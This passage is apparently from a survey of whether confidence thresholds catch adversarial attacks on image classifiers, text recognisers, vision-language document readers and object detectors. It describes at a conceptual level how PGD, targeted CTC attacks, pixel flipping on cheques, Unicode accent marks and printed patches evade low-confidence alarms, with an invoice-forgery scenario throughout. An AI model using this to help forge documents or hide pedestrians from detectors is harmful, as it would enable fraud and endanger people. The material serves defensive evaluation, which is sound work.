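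The broadest comparison is by Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They compared 71 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, most of them for CIFAR-10, with ordinarily trained versions of the same networks. They tested both groups on clean images, on common corruptions, and on images altered by two attacks, PGD and Squares, neither of which was designed to produce a high confidence score. Squares tries random changes within a size limit until the label flips.

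The table shows how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in four of the networks, measured by AUROC.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, against attacks | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet, against attacks | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On the ordinary ResNet-18, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on clean images and fairly well under Squares. Under PGD the relationship reversed, and wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones about nine times in ten. Grabinski and colleagues found the same reversal in the ordinary models' average scores. On common corruptions, however, many of those models' errors could still be identified by their low scores.

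Flagging high scores instead of low ones would work against PGD on this network, but it would also send the clerk nearly all the genuine images that the network reads correctly.

The difference between the two attacks probably comes more from when they stop than from what the attacker knows about the model. Squares stops as soon as the predicted class changes, when scores are low. A black-box attacker who can see scores could continue until the wrong class scored 0.9, although this would take more queries.

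In this table, the scores of networks trained against attacks identified errors better under attack than on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that such networks overfit to the attacks used in training. In later tests by Sournac and colleagues, however, the AUROC of a WideResNet with standard training against attacks fell from 0.87 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.85 on corrupted ones and 0.78 under a 20-step PGD attack. Selective risk, averaged over every threshold, rose from 3.4% to 7.1% and 23.4% respectively, partly because accuracy fell from 85% to 76% and 55%.

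Hein and colleagues instead tested images that contained only noise. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on such images, and it did so. They then altered the noise to make the network as confident as possible, and this optimised noise fooled it as completely as it fooled a network without that training. Only training on optimised noise helped against the attack. The attack directly targeted the confidence score, so the gap between the two kinds of noise comes from the optimisation. Because the images had no right answer, the test covers confidence on meaningless input but not on a real document that a model misreads.

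### Rising uncertainty in a landmine classifier

A more recent study seems to support Rawat and colleagues. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to classify simulated images as grenades, landmines, projectiles or rockets. They measured uncertainty by running each image through the network 100 times, each time randomly switching off a tenth of the units just before the final layer, and calculating the variance of the outputs.

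They took one correctly classified image and attacked it in several ways. Each attack produced a wrong label.

| Image | Size of change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 0.222 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 5.614 |

On this evidence, a trigger would catch stronger attacks most easily, whereas the CLIP study suggests the opposite. But the outputs were presumably raw logits, not probabilities, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, and the sum over four classes cannot exceed 1.

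With random switching just before the final layer, the variance of a logit grows with the square of the values that feed into it. If an attack made all those values five times as large, the variance would rise 25-fold, almost exactly the increase from the clean image to the stronger PGD attack. The gaps between the logits would also widen, raising the softmax score. A variance of 5.6 may therefore belong to an image that the classifier labelled with very high confidence. If so, the study does not contradict the CLIP result, because the two measured different things. It would also mean that the variance rose because the logits were large, and an attacker can avoid that rise by limiting the logits.

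The comparison with noise is even more limited because Lekhak and colleagues looked at only five noisy images, all from the training set. Four had low uncertainty. The network classified the fifth correctly but with an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than any of the FGSM results and lower than either PGD result. However, the images differ and there are few of them. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that other attacks might not show the same trend.

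### Confidence under ordinary corruption

The claim also assumes that noise lowers confidence, which is usually true but has many exceptions. The standard test is CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects, compression and other damage to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. Grabinski and colleagues found that, at level 4, ordinary networks were much more confident in their wrong answers than networks trained against attacks. But under fog and changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, the scores of the networks trained against attacks were less useful than those of the ordinary ones.

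The best method can also depend on how badly the images are damaged. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (October 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10-C for networks that produce varied predictions by randomly changing their activation functions. This method gave the best combination of accuracy and confidence under mild Gaussian noise, but the older method of randomly switching off units was more accurate under moderate and severe noise. A method chosen on slightly noisy images may therefore not be the best one for noisier images, such as those from a bad scanner.

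A network can be very confident when it is wrong. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes an ordinary network that read a noisy 3 as an 8 with 96.9% confidence. Under rotation, also a benign change, the network was even more confident in its errors, reading a turned 9 as a 5 with 98.8% confidence and a turned 1 as a 2 with 100%. These examples show that a threshold of 0.9 will miss some errors that no attacker caused, but Manchingal picked them to illustrate over-confidence, so they do not show how common it is. When the standard deviation of the noise on MNIST rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the same kind of network fell from 93% accuracy to 58%, so there could be many such errors.

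Rawat and colleagues tested four Bayesian networks, and one gave very high confidence scores to random noise images whose pixels had the same statistics as real digits.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the attacks try to achieve. The targeted attack on the invoice raises the probability of one chosen class. Most of the experiments here used untargeted attacks, which only lower the probability of the correct class. If an untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier lowers that probability to 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the attack has succeeded equally well however the remaining probability is divided. If it all goes to one wrong class, that class scores 0.999 and passes any reasonable threshold. If the nine wrong classes share it equally, each scores 0.11 and the trigger fires.

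Repeated attack steps tend to help one wrong class pull ahead of the others. Each step follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which increases each wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. A wrong class with a small lead therefore gets the largest increase at the next step, and its lead grows. FGSM calculates its direction only once, at the clean image, so it has no such feedback. This may be why the studies that found rising uncertainty relied so heavily on FGSM. *Scalable Multi-Class Bayesian Support Vector Machines for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2018), another of these studies, reports that FGSM raised uncertainty on MNIST so consistently that an uncertainty threshold could separate attacked digits from clean ones almost perfectly. The test included no noisy digits, so it doesn't show how many smudged but harmless digits the same threshold would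 have flagged.

In a two-class classifier, any probability taken from one class goes to the other, so every untargeted attack is in effect a targeted one. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguished photographs from AI-generated images with 99.8% accuracy on clean data. PGD attacks made it overly confident that generated images were natural. The paper compares attacked images only with clean ones.

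Whether an alteration raises or lowers uncertainty also depends on the starting level. A good digit classifier has an entropy close to zero on most clean digits, so almost any alteration can only raise it. Perhaps for this reason, an attack spread a standard model's probability over more classes in the MNIST examples in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025). CLIP gets more than a third of clean images wrong and presumably starts with much higher entropy, which leaves room for it to fall. A rise from near zero is also not enough to set off a trigger. If the confidence score drops from 0.999 to 0.95, uncertainty has increased, but the payment still goes through at a threshold of 0.9.

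Training also affects a model's confidence under attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in the ordinary way with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. Under PGD, the ordinary networks tended to give wrong answers with probabilities such as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The reinforcement-learning networks gave probabilities closer to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and their entropy stayed higher at every attack size. The paper attributes this to small gradients that keep changing direction, so that each step of the attack gains little. As with vanishing gradients, a different attack might still succeed, so the higher entropy is weak evidence of protection.

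An attacker can also target uncertainty itself. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attacks could raise or lower entropy, though raising it was easier.

Attacked images, then, do not always score higher than noisy ones. An attack that takes a single step, or stops as soon as the label flips, often leaves a score as low as noise does, and noise alone sometimes produces a confident error. But against an ordinarily trained image classifier, a white-box attack that continues for many steps tends to produce wrong answers with scores as high as those of correct ones, or higher, whereas under common corruptions a low score is still a useful sign of error. This evidence comes mainly from small photographs and from attacks that were not designed to raise confidence. Training against attacks weakens the effect but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. The supplier with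 the altered invoice can choose the kind of attack that works, so the average over attacks hardly matters to him.

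## Text recognition: confidence on altered documents

Most of the classifiers in the last section's experiments chose one label per image. A text recogniser produces a string whose length is not fixed in advance, so it combines many smaller scores into its confidence score. How it combines them affects what a trigger can detect.

### From a line of pixels to a score

Modern recognisers usually read a whole line at a time. Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), finds the lines on a page, rescales them and passes each one to a neural network. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, describe a version whose network produces 111 probabilities, one for each possible output, for every three pixels along the line.

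One character usually spans several of these positions, and some positions fall between characters. The network therefore has an extra output called the blank, which stands for "no new character here". To turn a sequence of outputs into text, the program merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks, so c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". A double character needs a blank between its two copies, or the two zeros in 1,400 would merge.

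Many different sequences, or alignments, collapse to the same text. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities:

p(t | x) = Σ y_1(a_1) × y_2(a_2) × … × y_M(a_M), where the sum runs over every alignment a that collapses to t

Here x is the image, t is the text, M is the number of positions, and y_i(a_i) is the probability that the network gives to symbol a_i at position i.

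Suppose an image is so narrow that it has only two positions, and the network considers only a 1, a 9 and the blank.

| Position | 1 | 9 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Three alignments give the text "1": two 1s (0.21), a 1 followed by a blank (0.42), and a blank followed by a 1 (0.06). Adding these gives "1" a likelihood of 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.09 for "9", and the remaining 0.22 is split among "19", "91" and an empty string.

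This likelihood makes a poor confidence score on its own because it shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of fifty characters has a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is only 0.61. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the k character probabilities. *Native Association* (2026), a paper on reading the shirt numbers of sports players, scores each number this way.

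But an average can hide one uncertain digit. If seven of the eight characters in "1,400.00" have a probability of 0.99 and one digit has a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.9 even though the recogniser is close to guessing that digit. Using the lowest probability instead would give 0.5 and set off the trigger. *Native Association* found that the choice made no difference for its numbers, but those were only one or two tokens long.

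Mor and Wolf (2018), in *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR*, compare the probabilities of the two most likely readings of the whole image and lower the confidence score if they are close. They found this highly effective at detecting a recogniser's ordinary errors.

### Raising the likelihood of a false string

The targeted attack on a classifier carries over to a CTC recogniser. The attacker minimises the CTC loss, −ln p(t′ | x′), where t′ is the false text and x′ the altered image, plus a penalty for visible changes:

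c · (−ln p(t′ | x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²

As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The likelihoods of all possible strings sum to one, so raising the likelihood of the false string takes probability away from the others, including the true one. Once the false string passes 0.5, no other string can be more likely, and further steps widen the lead that Mor and Wolf's score measures. A score built from the same character probabilities therefore tends to rise during the attack, as the softmax score does in a classifier.

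Song and Shmatikov ran the founding experiment with white-box access to Tesseract. They took 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend", and rendered one word of each pair in 16 fonts. They then ran 1,000 steps of the search to make Tesseract read the other word. Tesseract did so for 79% of the images in plain Courier and for 88% to 97% in the other fonts.

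Tesseract has a crude fail-safe: it returns nothing when an image looks too noisy. It rejected at most one in 120 attacked images (0.83%) in any font. In a separate test on 500 word images, the rejection rate rose with the size of the alterations, so this check limits how large they can be but does little against small ones.

Rejection is a coarser signal than a confidence score. A misread image that Tesseract accepts might have a score of 0.55 or 0.99, and a trigger set at 0.9 would catch only the first. Song and Shmatikov report no scores for their images. Papers on attacking text recognisers usually report only whether the wrong text came out, so readers can't tell whether a confidence trigger would have fired.

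### Confidence on altered cheques

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) is an exception. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. In this software, one model reads the amount from the digits and an independent model reads it from the words. The software flags a cheque if the readings differ or either model has low confidence, so an attacker must make both models return the same wrong amount with high confidence.

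The software works on black-and-white images, so the attack can only change a pixel from black to white or the reverse. To hide the changes, it flips pixels only along the edges of the writing. It uses the confidence scores that the software returns but needs no access to the models' internals. It first lowers both models' confidence in the true amount. It then compares false amounts by the lower of the two models' scores and picks the amount for which that score is highest. Finally, it flips the pixels that most raise each model's score for that amount.

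The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. In about three-quarters of those cases, both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. In one example, both read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. These high-confidence attacks flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. They took over 10,000 queries per cheque, which a bank might notice if the attacker sent them through the bank's app.

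These results show that attacked documents can get fairly high scores, but not how many would pass a strict trigger, since a score of 50% would fall below the invoice system's threshold of 0.9. The results may understate what an attacker could do, because the search, as Balkanski and colleagues describe it, stops once the false amount becomes the top reading. An attacker who can see the score could keep searching for a higher one. The 17% success rate suggests that requiring two readings to agree gives some protection, since the same paper reports rates near 100% against single-digit classifiers.

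The researchers also attacked Tesseract with images of 100 four-letter words. For about half of them, flipping one well-chosen pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. But in an image of the word "idle", flipping most of the pixels one at a time made Tesseract more confident in the correct reading. A random speck of dirt on that image would therefore probably do no harm, which fits the earlier explanation of why the effects of random noise do not accumulate.

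### What later stages make of the misread text

A later model that receives only text cannot detect that the image was altered. Song and Shmatikov demonstrated this with Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and a classifier that labels them positive or negative. They searched for small spelling changes that would reverse the label, then altered images of the reviews so that Tesseract would output those changed spellings. In one review, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk".

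On 250 of these images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. It started at 100% because the researchers used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They also kept only those that it was already known to mislabel when the text was changed, so the experiment measures how reliably an attack that works on text still works when the text is read from an image. Tesseract produced the intended text for 92% of the images.

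The attack can also control the classifier's confidence. The classifier gave the review in the example a positive score of 0.91 on the original text and 0.07 on the misread text, which amounts to 93% confidence that a favourable review was negative. The researchers had to replace about 30% of the words on average to push the score below 0.1. For a neural network trained on longer reviews from IMDb, changing only 1% to 2% of the words took the score for the correct label below 0.01. A second trigger on the classifier's score would accept such errors too.

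Misread reviews often contain odd phrases that a person would notice, but altered figures leave no such clue. Song and Shmatikov made Tesseract misread an email inviting a guest to a dinner, so that "Tuesday, May 19" became "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" became "50 minutes". They had to change the weekday and the date together to keep them consistent. An invoice forger would also have to keep the figures consistent if the software checks that the items add up to the total.

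A document system can also go wrong after the recogniser has finished. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, altered the text, the image and the boxes that record where each line sits on the page. On scanned forms, the F1 score of LayoutLMv3, a model that extracts fields from recognised text, fell by 29.2 points when they optimised the box positions to cause errors and by 28.9 when they shifted the boxes at random. On receipts, the drops were 28.2 and 23.4 points. Ordinary layout errors can therefore do almost as much damage as deliberate ones on some documents, and a confidence score set during recognition would not reflect them.

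### Watermarks and accents

Alterations are easier to see on white paper than in a photograph. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) hid their alterations inside a grey watermark like those used to mark documents as urgent or confidential. With white-box access to Calamari, another open-source recogniser, they made it output the text they had chosen for every image in their main tests.

Calamari read the clean images perfectly, but an ordinary watermark lowered its accuracy to 7% in Courier and to between 53% and 77% in four other fonts. When Chen and colleagues optimised the watermark towards the true text instead of a false one, accuracy returned to 100%. They say this strengthens the features of the correct text and raises the model's confidence in it, but they report no confidence scores. The method can evidently favour either reading, so a clerk can learn little from the presence of a watermark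 about whether the recognised text is right.

Deleting a letter took less alteration than replacing or inserting one, because the recogniser tends to treat a blurred letter as a blank, which then disappears from the text. A trigger that scores individual characters may miss the deletion. If "1,400" loses a zero, every remaining digit in the output "1,40" may have a high score.

An attacker who can supply only typed text still has some control over the pixels when that text is rendered as an image. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, includes accent marks that attach to any preceding letter. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used a genetic algorithm to choose and place these marks without access to the model's internals. They tested a filter for abusive language that renders text as an image and then reads it with TrOCR, Microsoft's recogniser.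 Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed rendering text and reading it back as a defence against hidden characters.

Adding up to five marks reduced the filter's performance from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to make it worse than guessing. People could still read the messages. In a survey of 200, at least 80% judged each listed example correctly. A company could remove unexpected accents before processing the text, but only if it receives the text in digital form.

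### Transfer and printing

Most of the high success rates come from attackers who have a copy of the recogniser, and these attacks often fail on a different one. Song and Shmatikov's images did not fool the older version of Tesseract, which separates the characters before reading them. They also failed against OCRopus, which first converts each pixel to black or white and so erases nearly all of the alteration. Balkanski and colleagues avoid that defence by working in black and white.

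In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, Xu, Chen and colleagues tested five models that read text in photographs, measuring how often images altered to fool one model also fooled another. Each attack succeeded almost every time on the model it was designed for, but only 6% to 33% of the images fooled another model. Between 21% and 27% fooled Baidu's commercial service. Many of these errors would be of little use to a fraudster, who needs the model to read a particular figure. The published examples include "books" read as "OOKS" and "graphic" as "9raphic".

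Even against the same recogniser, an attacker can't prepare one altered word and expect it to work in every document, because the network's output for a word depends on the words around it. The attacker has to run the search again for each page, which takes computing time but wouldn't much hinder someone forging a single invoice.

Altering a printed document is harder because scanning blurs fine detail, so the alteration has to be larger. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to read a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but the change was about five times as large as in their digital version and clearly visible. Changes large enough to survive scanning usually made Tesseract reject the image.

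To make the attack work on a printed word, they lowered the CTC loss much further than a digital attack needs, so that the model would be confident in the false reading. A forger who expects scanning to weaken the attack therefore has a reason to aim for a high confidence score, even if he knows nothing about the fail-safe trigger. But many documents are never scanned. The supplier can email his invoice as an image file, and Balkanski and colleagues point out that someone depositing a cheque by phone can replace the camera's input with a file.

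### Documents read by generative models

Many newer document readers are vision-language models, which take an image of the page and write out the text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. These models need no sum over alignments, because the probability of a text is a simple product:

p(t | x) = p(t_1 | x) × p(t_2 | x, t_1) × … × p(t_n | x, t_1, …, t_{n−1})

Each token's probability depends on both the image and the text already written, so a recognition model can give a word a high probability mainly because it fits the sentence, even where the scan is illegible. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues that a plausible value inferred from context should not count as a successful transcription.

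Attacks on these readers are at an early stage. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is a pilot study of DeepSeek-OCR, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. In the study's setup, the attacker can submit images and see only the resulting text, with no scores. The attack adds random patterns to the page, compares the outputs and moves the image in the direction that changes the text most. It uses at most 181 queries per page and changes each pixel by at most 8/255 before compression.

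None of the nine completed pages met the threshold for success, and the attempts to make the model write a chosen text also failed. On demonstration pages outside the formal test, the output sometimes broke down. The output for one page grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and the output for another shrank from 4,182 to 1,151. A check on output length could catch failures like these without a confidence score.

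The result is weak evidence that such readers are safe. An attack counted as a success only if the attacked page's text had a similarity of at most 0.05 to the original, so almost all of it had to change, whereas a fraudster needs to change only one digit. The similarity measure also gives a targeted search very little guidance. If the true and false versions of a 4,000-character page differ by one digit, their similarity is already 0.99975, so the search can improve it by only 0.00025. Sun and colleagues did not try a white-box attack, although the public weights would allow one.

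### Which scores a generative reader can offer

Token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a traditional recogniser's score. According to *RaV-IDP* (2026), Microsoft's Azure document service offers a confidence value based on these probabilities. *Native Association* notes that closed vision-language services don't provide them by default. With an open model, it recovers them by running the finished text through the model again, which adds about 10% to the processing time. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens to find short stretches of high entropy, because a score for the whole output can miss one misread symbol in a formula.

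When probabilities are unavailable, a designer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or have it read the page several times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested both methods with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising order forms, with no attacker involved. The table gives their results for real invoices. Its last column is the share of fields that a trigger could approve while keeping errors among them to 10%.

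| Score | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemini | Fields approved, Qwen / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five readings | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.6% / 0.1% |
| Combined checks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 39.3% / 42.6% |

The first two scores would send almost everything to a clerk, partly because the models were right on only 52% to 54% of the invoice fields, and partly because the scores ranked the errors badly. In one case, Gemini gave the time the page was printed as the date of issue, with a stated confidence of 0.94. The text was legible, so a score based on legibility would not have helped. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that designers test calibration on whatever the trigger acts on, because high confidence in each token does not mean that the system has put an amount on the right side of an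 account.

The combined score adds evidence from outside the model, such as whether a separate text recogniser finds the same value and whether the value appears in the same place as in similar documents. It gave the misread date a probability of 0.08. When Jin and colleagues also had the two models check each other, the share of invoice fields they could approve rose to 49%.

Checking whether repeated readings agree fails because it catches only errors that vary between readings. Jin and colleagues found that many errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value every time. A successful attack could easily have the same effect, since every reading starts from the same altered image.

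The combined score is more promising, but its error limit applies to documents like those used to set the threshold, and nobody had altered those to deceive it. Layout familiarity influenced the score most. A supplier who has sent the company genuine invoices for years already has a familiar layout, so he would mainly need to fool both the model and the separate recogniser. The low transfer rates between recognisers suggest that this would be harder than fooling one.

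## Object detection: false objects, wrong labels and missing boxes

A text recogniser that misreads a line usually still returns some text with a score. An object detector must determine how many objects an image contains and where they are, and it discards most of its guesses. A confidence trigger normally checks only the remaining guesses.

### From candidate boxes to reported objects

YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, divides an image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, describe how it scores them. Each box gets an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object at all, and a probability for each class on the assumption that it does. The confidence score is the product of the two:

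score = P(object) × P(class | object)

A box with an objectness of 0.95 and a person probability of 0.96 therefore scores 0.91 as a person. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first proposes thousands of regions that might contain an object and then classifies them.

Both designs produce far more boxes than there are objects, so a filter called non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It first deletes every box that scores below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.4, which it describes as common settings.

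In the invoice system, a low score sends the case to a clerk. In a detector, a low score deletes the box.

### False objects

Early adversarial patches could make a classifier label almost any photograph a toaster, but they failed against detectors, which examine many regions of an image separately. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, solved this by attacking the location and the label together. They pasted a small square into the top left corner of each photograph, set the training target to a television at that spot, and adjusted the square's pixels to reduce the error.

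In the four published examples, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels made Faster R-CNN report a television and nothing else. The television's score was 0.997 in one image and 1.000 in the other three. The detector's region proposals had clustered on the patch, so it missed the real objects. Mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy measure that penalizes missed and invented objects, fell from 75.1% to 1.0%.

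A low-confidence alarm would not fire on any of these images, because the only score it could check was almost perfect. The attack's effect did depend on the chosen label, with mAP falling to about 25% for a patch meant to look like a bicycle and to 33.5% for one meant to look like a boat. Saha and colleagues also point out that many false detections at the patch can lower mAP even if the detector still finds the real objects, so the drop doesn't by itself show how many objects disappeared.

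### Wrong labels and shifted boxes

A patch can also leave a box in place and change its label. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) made Faster R-CNN label a car as a bus with 91% confidence and a person as a teddy bear with 64%. An alarm that triggers below 90% confidence would catch the teddy bear error but not the bus error. In another example, two rectangular patches changed the label from person, at 100% confidence, to bird, at 96%.

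Zhu and colleagues also attacked the position of the box. In one image, they shifted a car's box sideways until its IoU with the correct box was 41%. A self-driving car might then treat the vehicle ahead as if it were in the next lane. The class score mainly reflects confidence in the label, so it could stay high when the position is wrong, but they give no score for this example.

Relabelling every object in a scene with a patch placed away from them is harder. When Saha and colleagues used a patch in the corner of the image to try to make YOLO give every object a chosen false label, mAP measured against the false labels rose from 0 to only 18.6%.

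### Missing boxes

Suppose a road camera's detector discards boxes that score below 0.3, and the car slows down if any remaining box scores below 0.6. A pedestrian is wearing a shirt with an adversarial patch. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Candidate box | Score without patch | Score with patch | Reported without patch | Reported with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, first box | 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.91 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | yes | no |
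| Pedestrian, second box | 0.85 × 0.94 = 0.80 | 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.25 | no, overlaps the first | no |
| Parked car | 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.95 | 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.94 | yes | yes |
| Bollard, mistaken for a person | 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22 | 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22 | no | no |

With the patch, the detector reports one parked car with a score of 0.94, and the alarm stays silent. If τ is the detector's threshold and a is the alarm's, the alarm can fire only when some reported box has a score s with

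τ ≤ s < a

The pedestrian's best score is 0.25, which is below τ, so no value of a will make the alarm fire on the pedestrian. Monitoring the average confidence of the reported boxes wouldn't help either, because it rises from 0.93 to 0.94 when the pedestrian's box disappears.

The alarm works when the score drops moderately. If fog lowered the pedestrian's score to 0.45, the detector would still report the box and the car would slow down. An attacker can avoid the alarm without producing a confident wrong answer, by lowering the score until the detector discards the correct box.

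Lowering the detector's threshold to 0.2 would recover the pedestrian, but the detector would also report the bollard as a person. Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a stop sign under attack, since attacked objects and harmless false detections both tend to score low. They tell the two apart by comparing several detectors. A lower threshold also only delays an attacker. In an example from *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), a detector with a threshold of 0.50 found nothing after about 75 steps of the attack. With a threshold of 0.25 it still found objects, but their boxes were inaccurate.

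A patch doesn't have to touch the object it hides. YOLO processes the whole image at once, so distant regions can affect a box's score. Saha and colleagues placed a patch in the corner of the image, away from every object of the class they wanted to hide. The patch covered less than 6% of the image. They lowered only the probability of that class, not the objectness scores. Across 20 classes, mAP fell from 76% to 55%. Attacking objectness instead lowered it to 58%. Their detector kept boxes with scores as low as 0.005, so these results count some boxes that a threshold of 0.3 would remove.

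An attacker may not need access to the model's internals. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a black-box method that suppressed its target in 77.5% of tests, with patches that typically covered 8.3% of the image.

### When the detector returns a box in the wrong place

Patches don't always make the box disappear. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*) trained a separate patch against each of eleven models, with full access to the model's internals, and pasted it onto the middle of a person. Six of the models were ordinary detectors and five were compact vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box. The researchers counted only images in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square, to exclude failures caused just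 by covering the person up.

The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of those images.

| Model | Person lost | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s, detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| GDINO-Base, detector that accepts text prompts | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B, vision-language | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |

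Qwen3-VL-2B missed the person least often of these four models, but when it did, it still returned a box, usually on neither the person nor the patch. It gives no confidence score with the box, so a trigger has nothing to check. On street scenes filmed from a moving car, its failure rate rose to 39.7%, and it again never returned an empty answer. PaliGemma 2 mostly returned nothing, and Liang and colleagues conclude that a model's output format affects the type of failure more than its model family does.

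In a test where every image contains exactly one person, a missing box is the only one of these failures that a later stage can notice, because an empty answer must be wrong. On a road, an empty answer is often correct, so a later stage can't tell from it alone that a box is missing.

### Printed patches

Liang and colleagues added their patches digitally. The camera, lighting and viewing angle can weaken a printed patch. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured how much YOLOv5's confidence fell when they put printed patches on objects in an indoor scene. The patches were about 7 cm wide, or 11 cm for the tennis racket.

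| Object | Mean confidence without patch | Mean confidence with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.78 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Spoon | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Picture of a person | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.51 |

A confidence of 0 presumably means the detector returned no box. With the road camera's settings, the alarm would usually fire for the plant and never for the cup.

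The effect was fragile. Tilting the tennis racket's patch by 30 degrees in one direction brought the racket's confidence back up to 0.77, and tilting the bottle's patch by 60 degrees brought the bottle's back up to 0.71. A different patch, designed to disrupt detection across the whole scene, lost its effect when the image was overexposed and failed under some colours of light. In one comparison, mAP was 0.14 with digitally simulated coloured light but 0.40 with a real coloured lamp, so a test that only edits images can make a patch look more dangerous than it is.

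More recent measurements also vary widely. In a road test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector gave a pedestrian holding a blank sheet of paper a confidence above 0.9. When the pedestrian held a patch printed on A4 paper, the detector did not detect the pedestrian. By contrast, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that a printed version of DPatch lowered YOLOv3's average confidence in five objects only from 0.96 to 0.88. Confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58, while confidence in the potted plant rose from 0.81 to 0.87.

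Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The detector's average precision for people (mAP for a single class) rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

These limits give a low-confidence alarm some value. A patch that partly works may leave an object with a score between 0.3 and 0.6, which is high enough for the detector to report the object but low enough to trigger the alarm. This could happen in at least a few frames as a car approaches, because the angle and distance keep changing. An attacker can make it less likely by optimising the patch over many random sizes, rotations and brightness levels, a method called expectation over transformation.

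### APRICOT and the uncertainty of false detections

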